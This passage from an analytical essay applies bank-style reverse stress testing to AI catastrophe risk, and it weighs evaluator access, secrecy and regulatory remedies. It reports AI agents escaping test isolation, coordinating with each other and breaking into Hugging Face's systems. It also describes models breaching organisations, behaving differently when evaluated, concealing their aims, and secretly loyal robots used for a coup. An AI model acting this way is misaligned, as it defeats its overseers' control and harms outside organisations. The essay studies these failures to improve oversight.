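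This combination is fatal even though its death toll would be no greater than the sum of the two disasters' separate tolls, since they would mostly kill the same people. A tester who looked only for deaths beyond that sum would miss it. The example probably exaggerates the danger, because communities remote enough to escape a pandemic would often escape the second disaster too.

*Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, a reply from the campaign group Existential Risk Observatory, objects to RAND's failure threshold. It argues that an AI system could take control without killing many people and then cause extinction at any pace. The reply cites the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed 1,150 people, or about 0.01% of the Dutch population, before the country surrendered. The example understates the force involved, because the German army had already invaded. But RAND's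 result does depend on its threshold, and it tells us little about whether a country could contain a smaller disaster.

*Classifying global catastrophic risks* (Avin, Wintle and colleagues, 2018) takes a broader approach. It sorts catastrophes by the critical systems they break, how the damage spreads around the world, and why people fail to prevent or limit it. A critical system, such as the food supply, is one whose disruption could greatly reduce humanity's ability to survive in its current form. The paper's eight scenarios include weaponised AI.

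Sorting disasters this way shows where different causes lead to the same damage. An asteroid, a volcanic super-eruption and a nuclear war could all block sunlight and ruin harvests, so a way to produce food without much sunlight would help with all three. Different AI risks can likewise disrupt hospitals, as in the earlier example of an outbreak combined with a cyberattack.

Avin and colleagues tabulated the critical systems and the ways damage spreads. They did not tabulate failures of prevention, because that would have split each scenario into too many versions. But misalignment, misuse and conflict probably interact most through those failures. For example, Avin and colleagues list unresolved political conflicts among the things that undermine international cooperation.

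### Misalignment with misuse

Anyone who wants to seize a country by force normally needs help from soldiers and officials, who can refuse or warn others. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this safeguard. Filan (2025) interviewed Davidson about the paper in *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*.

The paper describes three ways this could happen. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only them. A few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan, persuade and hack. Or the head of an AI project could build systems with a secret loyalty, such as military robots that pass every security test and later carry out a coup.

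Secret loyalty is the strongest published scenario for this pair. A government buys robots that secretly serve a plotter, so they are misaligned from the government's point of view but work as intended from the plotter's. The robots replace soldiers who might refuse his orders. He may also be in charge of the people who test the robots, which would make the tests less likely to reveal the hidden loyalty.

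I think the plot itself is simply misuse. Real misalignment might even protect the country, because a plotter who can't be sure his robots will obey him may not dare to use them. The scenario is therefore weak evidence that misalignment makes misuse worse. But the same tests for hidden aims would help whether a person planted the aim or it arose by accident in training.

The other form of this pair is a system that goes wrong while carrying out a harmful request. Criminals who demand a ransom have a reason to limit the damage, because a ruined victim can't pay. If their AI agent spreads an attack much further than they asked, that incentive no longer limits the damage. Something similar happened without AI in 2017, when the NotPetya malware, aimed at Ukraine, spread to companies around the world.

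However, a system that does not reliably do what criminals want may also fail to carry out their attack. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) treats misuse and misalignment as separate mechanisms that can coexist. Vermeer reports that developers have observed AI systems capable of deception. The steps from deception to a coup, or to an attack that goes further than its author planned, are conjecture.

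### Misuse with conflict

A country under cyberattack needs to know who is responsible. Suppose that in a normal year criminals carry out nine serious attacks on its power grid for every one by a rival state, and that technical evidence can't distinguish them. An attack then has a 10% chance of coming from the rival. If a crisis makes the rival ten times as likely to attack, the chance rises to

10 / (10 + 9) = 53%

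A government that retaliates whenever its rival is more likely than not to be responsible would now retaliate, with a 47% chance of being wrong.

Now suppose that AI tools have also tripled the number of attacks by criminals. The true chance that the rival is responsible is then 10 / (10 + 27), or 27%. A government still using the old figures would retaliate and be wrong 73% of the time. The crisis makes the government unwilling to wait for an investigation, and misuse makes its past experience misleading.

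RAND's report on extinction contains the most serious published version of this danger. Deception is one of the three routes to nuclear use it describes. False messages about an adversary could persuade leaders that they must strike, or manipulated technical data could make them think they were under attack. RAND doubted that the resulting war would cause extinction, but the war would almost certainly overwhelm a country's ability to contain the harm.

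Some evidence supports the first link in the chain, that AI makes attackers more capable. More than 100 experts wrote the second International AI Safety Report, published in February 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. A commentary by the think tank BISI, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, highlights the report's finding that 23% of the highest-performing biological AI tools have a high potential for misuse.

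Potential for misuse doesn't mean that an attack will succeed. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that researchers have to compare people who use AI with similar people who use ordinary sources, and that good answers to biology questions don't show that someone could succeed in a laboratory.

Evidence on how governments would react comes mostly from exercises. In one RAND exercise, an AI system controls robots, drones, and water and power supplies. A later series dealt with AI that helps people make a biological threat. The report on that series, *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), proposes better biological surveillance, monitoring of how dangerous capabilities spread, and more intelligence work. All of these would also help a government work out who was behind an attack. But exercises only show how people behave when they know the crisis is invented.

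There is some reason to doubt the chain's last link. States have suffered many cyberattacks of uncertain origin without going to war over them, and leaders who know that a crisis attracts provocateurs may wait for better evidence. A nuclear war is also fatal without any misuse of AI, so the minimal fatal combination there is the war alone, and misuse matters only because it makes the war more likely.

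### Misalignment with conflict

Rivalry can weaken both the tests that would reveal misalignment and the willingness to act on their results. In *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and co-authors, an American company finds evidence that its most capable system is misaligned while a Chinese competitor is only months behind. In one ending the company keeps using the system, which eventually wipes out humanity. In the other it returns to a safer system and people stay in charge. The company faces the same misaligned system in both endings, and the outcome depends on what it decides under pressure from its competitor.

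Suppose two developers can each either test carefully or rush. Each gains 6 if both test and 5 if both rush. If only one rushes, it gains 8 and the other gains 1. Each does better by rushing whatever the other does. This pressure leads both to rush and gain 5, when each would have gained 6 if both had tested.

But a state that rushes may end up with weapons that don't obey it. If a developer that rushes loses 3 points because its systems are unreliable, the figures change.

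| | Other developer tests | Other developer rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Test | 6 | 1 |
| Rush | 5 | 2 |

Each developer's best choice is now to test if the other tests and to rush if the other rushes, so the outcome depends on what each expects of the other. Conflict destroys the trust that would let both test. Rivalry therefore doesn't always reduce safety, as Sienicki and Sienicki also note, but hostile rivals are the most likely to rush.

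The claim that rival states would cut back testing during a military crisis is an extrapolation from evidence about companies and from models and experiments. BISI's commentary describes companies as already facing a trade-off between speed and thorough testing, made harder because some systems behave differently when tested. OpenAI's safety framework, described earlier, also allows the company to respond to less careful competitors. Sienicki and Sienicki cite mathematical models and experiments in which competition encourages risky choices, but warn that applying these results to real development depends on the assumptions behind them.

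Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, said in PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* that the gap between the pace of AI progress and effective safeguards "remains a critical challenge". Sienicki and Sienicki write such a gap as a subtraction:

gap = what AI systems can do − what people can control

Nobody has a common scale for the two quantities, so the formula can't produce a number. We can't tell whether safeguards are strong enough just from whether the gap is widening or constant. Bengio's statement is a reason to worry about hasty testing, but it doesn't show how close any country is to losing control.

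Conflict could also make a state unwilling to shut down a system it depends on. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that an organisation may keep the authority to switch a system off but have no acceptable way to provide essential services without it. Governments faced a similar problem in 2008 and 2009, when they rescued banks because they could not do without them. A general whose air defences run on a suspect AI model would face a harder choice, since switching it off might invite an attack.

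*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) warns that failures of advanced AI could disrupt several essential services at once, and recommends that governments prepare emergency procedures. Armed forces already train to fight with broken equipment, so a state could keep a fallback in case its AI fails and practise using it. It is uncertain whether a state would pay for one while racing a rival.

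### What a third danger adds

If two of the dangers are already fatal together, adding the third does not create a new minimal combination, but it can still determine whether the country, or humanity, recovers.

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, distinguish three layers of defence: preventing a catastrophe, responding before it becomes global, and being resilient enough that some people survive it. Misalignment and misuse mainly threaten prevention, while conflict threatens all three. Sienicki and Sienicki provide a formula for the last step. In simpler notation, if Q is the chance of avoiding permanent loss after a catastrophe,

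P(permanent loss) = P(catastrophe) × (1 − Q) + P(permanent loss without a catastrophe)

The last term covers outcomes such as people gradually handing over control until they can't take it back. Suppose the chance of such an outcome is 0.1%, the chance of a catastrophe is 2%, and Q is 95%. The total chance of permanent loss is then 2% × 5% + 0.1% = 0.2%. If a war cuts Q to 70%, because countries no longer share medicines, food or information, the total becomes 2% × 30% + 0.1% = 0.7%. The war more than triples the chance of permanent loss, even though the catastrophe is no more likely.

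In other cases, two of the dangers are survivable together but become fatal when the third is added. For example, agents of a hostile state might steal a model without knowing that it has hidden, unintended aims. In peacetime, the developer could warn them and help stop the model if it got out of control. In a crisis, the developer might say nothing, and the thieves might not believe a warning anyway.

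I know of no published scenario that works through misalignment, misuse and conflict together in detail. The closest is *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), which is more general. It contrasts a single decisive event with an accumulation of smaller AI failures that weakens society until it can't absorb another shock. These failures start locally, spread through a network and amplify one another. For instance, a software bug in one model might trigger failures in the systems that depend on it. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a similar route, in which disturbances that would be manageable separately happen together and weaken the response, but they don't claim that this route is more likely than others.

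Each added condition makes a scenario less likely. In the earlier barrier example, the only fatal combination that included all three dangers was among the least likely, even when a crisis made theft more likely. A combination of all three belongs near the top of the list only if one of them tends to cause the others, and conflict is the most likely to do so.

### Safeguards that failed together in 2026

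In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating with one another and that about 700 had joined the attack. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), the company traced the attack to its agents on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

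Anthropic also disclosed in July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, July 2026).

At OpenAI, at least two safeguards failed in the same incident. The agents did not stay isolated, and the company did not realize they were behind the attack until it was over. At Anthropic, the breaches were discovered months after the first one occurred.

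Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish a common cause, which disables several safeguards at once, from a failure that spreads from one safeguard to the next. A misconfigured test is of the first kind, so adding safeguards that depend on the same configuration would not help much.

Neither case involved a malicious user or a hostile state, so neither is evidence that misalignment, misuse and conflict combine. The Hugging Face attack does support one link between misuse and conflict, because even the company running the agents needed days to recognise them as the source. We can only guess whether a government would have waited that long to respond if the attack had hit its power grid during a crisis.

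### Does one route dominate?

Some researchers think the combinations are a distraction because one danger alone is enough to cause a catastrophe. The Existential Risk Observatory, in its reply to RAND, treats loss of control as the main threat and argues that once an AI system is capable enough to take over, the risk exists whether it comes from misalignment or from a malicious person. The Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* quotes an expert who expects AI systems to surpass humans in about five years unless something changes course, and who thinks human disempowerment and extinction could be more likely than not. This could happen quickly through a rogue AI or slowly through gradual disempowerment, and neither requires a war or an attacker.

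Chin classes one form of misuse, using AI to make weapons of mass destruction, as a linear risk, in which one capable model in the wrong hands leads directly to harm. For such a risk, a government would do better to secure the model than to study how it interacts with everything else.

Another argument for treating the dangers separately is that expected losses add up even when the events are related, as Sienicki and Sienicki point out. If two dangers each have a 10% chance of causing a loss of €10 billion, the total expected loss is €2 billion whether they always happen together or never do. An official who cared only about the average loss could assess them one by one.

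But a reverse stress test concerns whether losses exceed a threshold. If a country can absorb €15 billion, the chance of exceeding that is 1% when the two dangers are independent and 10% when they always coincide, although the expected loss is the same. The argument also assumes that each danger does the same damage whether or not the other is present. If one disables the safeguards against the other, losses are larger when both occur.

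The expert quoted by the Imagining the Digital Future Center gives *AI 2027* as an example of a rogue AI, but in that story the company keeps using the system largely because it has a rival. If people would still lose control without the rivalry, that is evidence that misalignment is enough by itself. If they would instead have time to fix the problem, the loss of control depends on both misalignment and rivalry.

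Which combinations stand out probably depends on how capable the AI systems are. A system that could hide its aims, prevent its own shutdown and outmanoeuvre every government would defeat all three barriers by itself, and war or misuse would add little. A weaker system would need people to have already disabled some of the barriers, through rivalry, dependence or theft. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that specialised systems can be dangerous if institutions rely on them enough, but they don't claim to have shown that current systems could cause an existential catastrophe. The barrier example had no single fatal condition only because the map was based on the assumption that a misaligned system could not stop engineers from shutting it down or governments from working together.

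## Who could run such tests for AI, and what would follow from a bad result?

To find out whether a misaligned AI system could stop engineers from switching it off, outsiders need the company that built it to give them access. A bank supervisor with a comparable question can demand the bank's records.

### What gives a bank test its force

Kathryn Judge writes in *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, a study for Microsoft, that in a typical bank stress test the regulator supplies the scenario, the bank supplies the data, and the regulator runs its own model. If the bank would end up short of capital, the regulator usually makes it keep more by giving up dividends or share buybacks.

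Since 2020 the Federal Reserve has turned each large bank's result directly into a requirement. It takes the fall in the bank's capital ratio during the test, adds a year of planned dividends, and makes the bank hold that much above the regulatory minimum. Suppose the invented bank's ratio falls by 3 percentage points in the test and its dividends would cost another 0.5. With a minimum of 4.5%, it must keep a ratio of at least

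4.5% + 3% + 0.5% = 8%

or accept limits on what it pays shareholders. If it had lost 5 points in the test, it would need 10%.

The capital ratios of large American banks have risen from about 5% to 12% or more since the financial crisis. Barr (2025), in *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing*, gives stress tests part of the credit. He is a Federal Reserve governor who used to run them, so he isn't a neutral judge.

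The tester also has to be independent of the bank and its political allies, unlike OFHEO, which regulated Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Before 2008, banks paid credit-rating agencies to rate the mortgage securities the banks had created, and the agencies often gave high ratings to securities that later failed.

### Which of these exist for AI?

Access has improved the most. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators access like an employee's. He cited the precedent of banking, where some supervisors work alongside a bank's staff. A team from METR has since started work on these terms, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

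Six METR employees have office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Customer data, legally privileged information and the models' architecture remain off limits, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing what was redacted.

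The ban on customer data could limit a reverse stress test. One condition in the barrier example was that hospitals, banks and power companies all depend on the same model. METR could not check this without at least a summary of who Anthropic's customers are.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee-like access" in September, but the terms the company announced in November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, were narrower. It chose Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months, examining whether models try to subvert the company's controls. None of the assessors can read the staff's internal messages, according to a researcher quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts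 Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme but concludes that it falls short of Altman's promise. OpenAI responded to such criticism by saying that no standards for this work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

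Independence is weaker, because the companies choose their evaluators and can end the arrangement. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke, and social ties that would disqualify an accountant from an audit. METR has disclosed that some staff have such ties and that it shares a research centre with employees of AI companies. But METR also published details of the Hugging Face attack that were embarrassing for OpenAI, so access on a company's terms can still produce unwelcome findings.

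Commercial ties between evaluators and AI companies are a further problem. Anthropic pays Accenture to evaluate it, and the two already run a joint business group, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* in Tom's Guide. A group of evaluators argues in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, and the rating agencies' record supports them.

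AI has no remedy comparable to a limit on a bank's dividends. In the White House accord of 29 September 2026, six companies agreed to have internal controls, an internal team to check them, an external auditor and an independent board committee to enforce repairs. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism. If an auditor finds a serious weakness, the company's own board decides what to do about it.

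The companies have since agreed to hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The board committees will "aim" to meet by that January date.

The law can also punish a company after something goes wrong. The US Federal Trade Commission is investigating several developers, and California has sued OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general counts 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". A lawsuit can make a company more careful, but a bank has to hold more capital as soon as it does badly in a test, before anyone has lost money.

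A closer counterpart for AI would be a limit on what a model may do. A regulator could keep a model away from the internet, or from customers' payment systems, until the developer had fixed the weakness. As with capital, the limit could be stricter after a worse result.

Limits on one developer would not solve every problem. Judge points out that bank regulators hesitate to run public tests without a backstop like the one the Treasury provided in 2009. If a government announced that its hospitals could not keep operating after the shutdown of one AI model, it would need a plan and the money to give them another. Without both, officials would have a reason not to run the test.

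### Who would write the scenario?

In the EU, developers that sign the general-purpose AI code of practice, published in July 2025, write their own scenarios for each systemic risk they identify, such as loss of control or cyberattacks. Writing scenarios risk by risk makes it easy to consider one danger at a time, as companies do in their own frameworks. Signing the code is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act imposes the underlying duties. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers that breach those duties up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

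Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) propose that the US government write the scenario and insurers estimate their losses from it. Their model is the terrorism-insurance exercise that inspired *Dark Speculation*. Each year a Treasury office publishes an imagined attack, and all but the smallest insurers must estimate how much they would lose. At least 90% respond, and a third party combines and anonymises the answers before the Treasury sees them. The whole insurance programme costs the government only $4 million to $7 million a year to run.

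The 2026 exercise already uses a combined scenario, in which terrorists crash a cargo plane full of fuel onto data centres in Virginia and, at about the same time, others attack a large cloud provider with malware. But it is a forward test. A reverse test would start from a loss, such as one large enough to bankrupt half the insurers, and work back to what could cause it.

Insurers would probably answer the forward question better than the reverse one, because they know little about how a misaligned system might get past its safeguards. Carpenter and colleagues also accept that an AI catastrophe could be global and trigger other catastrophes, which would be hard to cover in an exercise built around single attacks. An insurer faces no consequences for reporting an alarming number, so it has little reason to distort its answer, but nobody is required to fix anything in response.

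*Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, proposes a way to close that gap between finding a risk and acting on it. The proposal covers the systems that developers use internally, such as those that help with research, and borrows from Basel III, the international capital rules that followed the financial crisis. Developers would report dangerous capabilities, signs of autonomy and security breaches to a government clearinghouse, which would pass each report to specialists who could defend against the danger.

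Three measures would then determine how strong a developer's safeguards must be: the computing power at risk, the hours red teams have spent attacking the system, and a score for how robust its alignment is. If capabilities grew faster, stronger safeguards would automatically become compulsory. The rule would be agreed in advance so that a developer under pressure from a rival could not argue its way out at the last moment.

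The proposal's measures are its weak part. Red-team hours measure only effort, so 10,000 hours by poor testers would count for more than 1,000 by good ones. An AI could get a high alignment score because it hides its aims well. The proposal includes a plan to validate the system through exercises, but it has no results yet.

Regulators could copy bank rules more literally by requiring developers to hold capital against the risk of misalignment. Suppose a company with $10 billion of revenue had to hold 5% of that revenue ($0.5 billion) for a model whose reasoning outsiders can check, and 30% ($3 billion) for one whose reasoning they cannot. The company would then have a reason to build models that outsiders can check. The money could not contain a catastrophe, so the requirement would be useful only as an incentive. It would also have to depend on how far outsiders can check the model, not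 on how well the model behaves in tests, because otherwise it would favour systems that conceal their aims.

In January 2026 the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee called for stress tests of AI-driven financial-market shocks, according to Claims Journal's *UK Lawmakers Call for AI Stress Tests on Banks as Risks Mount*. More than three-quarters of British financial firms use AI, and the committee thought regulators were waiting too long to act. An external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee told it that such a test would be valuable. The Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates how firms treat customers, promised to consider the recommendations. The Treasury appointed two "AI Champions" from the banking industry to help firms adopt AI safely.

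| Proposal or arrangement | Who writes the scenario or sets the scope | Who answers | What follows from a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord and embedded evaluators | Company and evaluator | Evaluator | Published findings; the company's board decides on repairs |
| EU code of practice | Developer | Developer | Possible fines under the AI Act |
| Insurance exercise | US Treasury | Insurers | Better loss estimates, no penalty |
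| Early-warning system | No fixed scenario; three measures of risk | Developers, through reports | Stronger safeguards, automatically |
| Capital against misalignment | Regulator | Developer | A larger capital requirement |
| UK tests of finance | Financial regulators | Financial firms | Not yet decided |

The British regulators are the best prepared to start, because they already have legal power over the firms and access to their data, but their test would cover the smallest part of the danger. The early-warning system is the only proposal here with an automatic remedy that limits the AI itself, but it depends on measurements that nobody can yet make reliably.

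### Should the tests be secret?

Bank trade associations sued the Federal Reserve in December 2024, objecting that it sets binding requirements with models and scenarios that the public cannot comment on. They have a reasonable case, since a mistake in a secret model could cost a bank billions and nobody outside the Fed could find it. The error in the 300-basis-point formula was easy to spot because the framework was public. In 2025 the Fed said it would publish its models and annual scenarios for comment, and proposed averaging two years of results so that requirements would change less from year to year.

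Barr voted against the Fed's proposals. He compares full disclosure to handing out the questions before an exam. In the late 2010s, he says, some banks that could guess the questions bought "macro hedges", short-term contracts that would pay out in a deep recession like the one in the test. They were cheap because investors thought such a recession very unlikely.

Suppose the invented bank buys one that would pay €0.5 billion. Its ratio after the stress rises from 9% to

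(4.5 + 0.5) / 50 = 10%

But the contract soon expires, and a new one costs far more once a recession has begun, so the bank is hardly any safer even though it does better in the test.

Barr also worries that each round of comments could weaken the test, because banks will comment on the parts of a model that make their requirements too high and have no reason to mention the parts that make them too low. He also worries that the models may go out of date, as OFHEO's did, if every change needs a public consultation. He would rather separate the tests from capital requirements and raise the fixed requirements to compensate. The separation would remove the legal argument for publishing the models.

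A developer that knew the questions could train its model to answer them, so the case for keeping tests secret also applies to AI. But keeping the test from the company may not be enough, because an AI system, unlike a bank's loans, may perform better when it is being tested. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI showed that models' awareness of being evaluated affects how they behave.

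A combined scenario may be especially easy for a model to recognise as a test, because a simulated company in which the alarms fail, the staff are away and a war breaks out on the same afternoon doesn't look like ordinary work. Evaluators can partly avoid this problem by examining records of what a model did when nobody was testing it, and Apollo will look for attempts at subversion during OpenAI's internal use. But those records will contain few or no crises.

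A workable compromise would be to publish the failure threshold, the method and the rules for what follows, but keep each year's scenarios secret until after the test. Outsiders could then check past scenarios while the developer prepared for new ones, though results from different years would be harder to compare. In Microsoft's *AI Testing and Evaluation*, a podcast series on testing in other fields, one of the company's policy directors says that early choices about testing have sometimes been difficult to reverse. That is a reason to decide what to publish and when before a legal dispute forces the decision, as may happen at the Fed.

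### One developer or the whole system?

Testing one developer at a time lets the evaluator work with one set of records and makes it clear who must repair what. Pooling information about several rivals' weaknesses in one exercise would be slow to negotiate and would create a valuable target for thieves.

However, a developer testing alone could miss every fatal combination. It can check whether its models are misaligned, its testing is rushed and its security is weak against theft. But in the original barrier example, all four fatal combinations also needed a great-power crisis, which no company can test.

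An AI company could still assume a crisis, much as the banks in the ECB's exercise assumed wars. It could then ask whether its staff would detect a theft during the crisis, or whether they would keep testing carefully while a rival rushed ahead. It could not find out whether governments would respond together, or whether the rival's systems would fail at the same time as its own.

Suppose three developers each serve 100 hospitals and could take on 50 more at short notice. Each plans to send its hospitals to the other two if it has to shut its model down. Each plan works if only one developer shuts down, because the other two have room for exactly 100 more hospitals. But if the same flaw forces two of them to shut down, 200 hospitals will need a new supplier and the third developer will have room for only 50. The same problem arises when many banks plan to sell the same assets. Only someone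 who sees all three developers' plans would notice it.

Finance offers an estimate of how much a test of one firm can leave out. In Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, investors who use similar AI systems tend to make the same mistakes together, and the systems then learn from prices that their own trades have moved. Losses in extreme events grow by a factor of

M = 1 / (1 − r)

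where r is larger when more investors use AI, when their systems are more alike, and when prices feed back more strongly into the predictions. Meng and Chen put r between 0.15 and 0.35, which makes extreme losses 18 to 54% larger. A loss of €1 billion in a test that treats the market's behaviour as fixed could therefore be as much as €1.54 billion. If the systems' errors were unrelated, r would be zero and the test would be right.

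The figures are rough. Meng and Chen infer how many investors use AI partly from how similar investors' holdings have become, and that similarity could have other causes. Their data are also quarterly and include few crises.

Developers have taken a small step beyond testing only their own models. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own alignment tests on each other's public models (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*). The exercise does not show what would happen if both companies' systems failed together.

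The two kinds of test could be combined. A public body would write one scenario, including the crisis, and each developer would report how its own barriers would hold up. The public body would combine these reports with what it knows about hospitals, power companies and the government's own plans, and look for sets of failures that no developer could see. It would need legal access to the developers, which the White House accord does not provide. It would also have to judge its own government honestly, and a government may not want anyone to write down how it would behave in a war.

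### A list of ways to cause a catastrophe

A successful search would produce a ranked list of the easiest routes to disaster, which could help a terrorist group or hostile state choose targets.

A scenario's level of detail greatly affects how much it would help an attacker. An attacker would learn almost nothing from "hasty testing, a stolen model and a crisis", but would get serious help from the name of the company whose model most hospitals use and the hour when its security team is smallest. The US terrorism exercise publishes the coordinates of its imagined plane crash and describes the damage, but not how to hijack the plane. It keeps the insurers anonymous, so its secrecy protects the firms that respond more than the places at risk.

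Whether to publish also depends on how quickly defenders can act. Suppose attackers have a 1% chance per year of finding and using a combination that remains secret, and that repairs take two years because few people know about the problem. The total chance is about 2%. If publication raises the yearly chance to 4% but leads to repairs within three months, the total is

4% × 0.25 = 1%

so publishing is safer. If repairs would take a year even with publicity, the total is 4% and secrecy is safer. A software fault may be of the first kind, while a country's dependence on one model is probably of the second. Software researchers often report a fault to the company privately and publish after it has had time to fix it, which avoids much of this choice when a quick fix exists.

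Secrecy is also risky because a company can hide an embarrassing finding by calling it hazardous. Anthropic shares some information with evaluators but doesn't publish it, partly because malicious actors could use it and partly because some of it is commercially sensitive. An outsider who sees only a redaction can't tell which reason applies. METR's right to dispute redactions in public helps, but a dispute doesn't settle whether a redaction is justified.

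An official with security clearance and no stake in the company could decide instead. The public version of a reverse stress test could then give the failure threshold, the number of fatal combinations, the barriers that failed most often and the deadline for repairing them. It would leave out the combinations until the repairs were finished. Outside researchers could not check for missing conditions in the meantime, so a second team with full access would have to do so.
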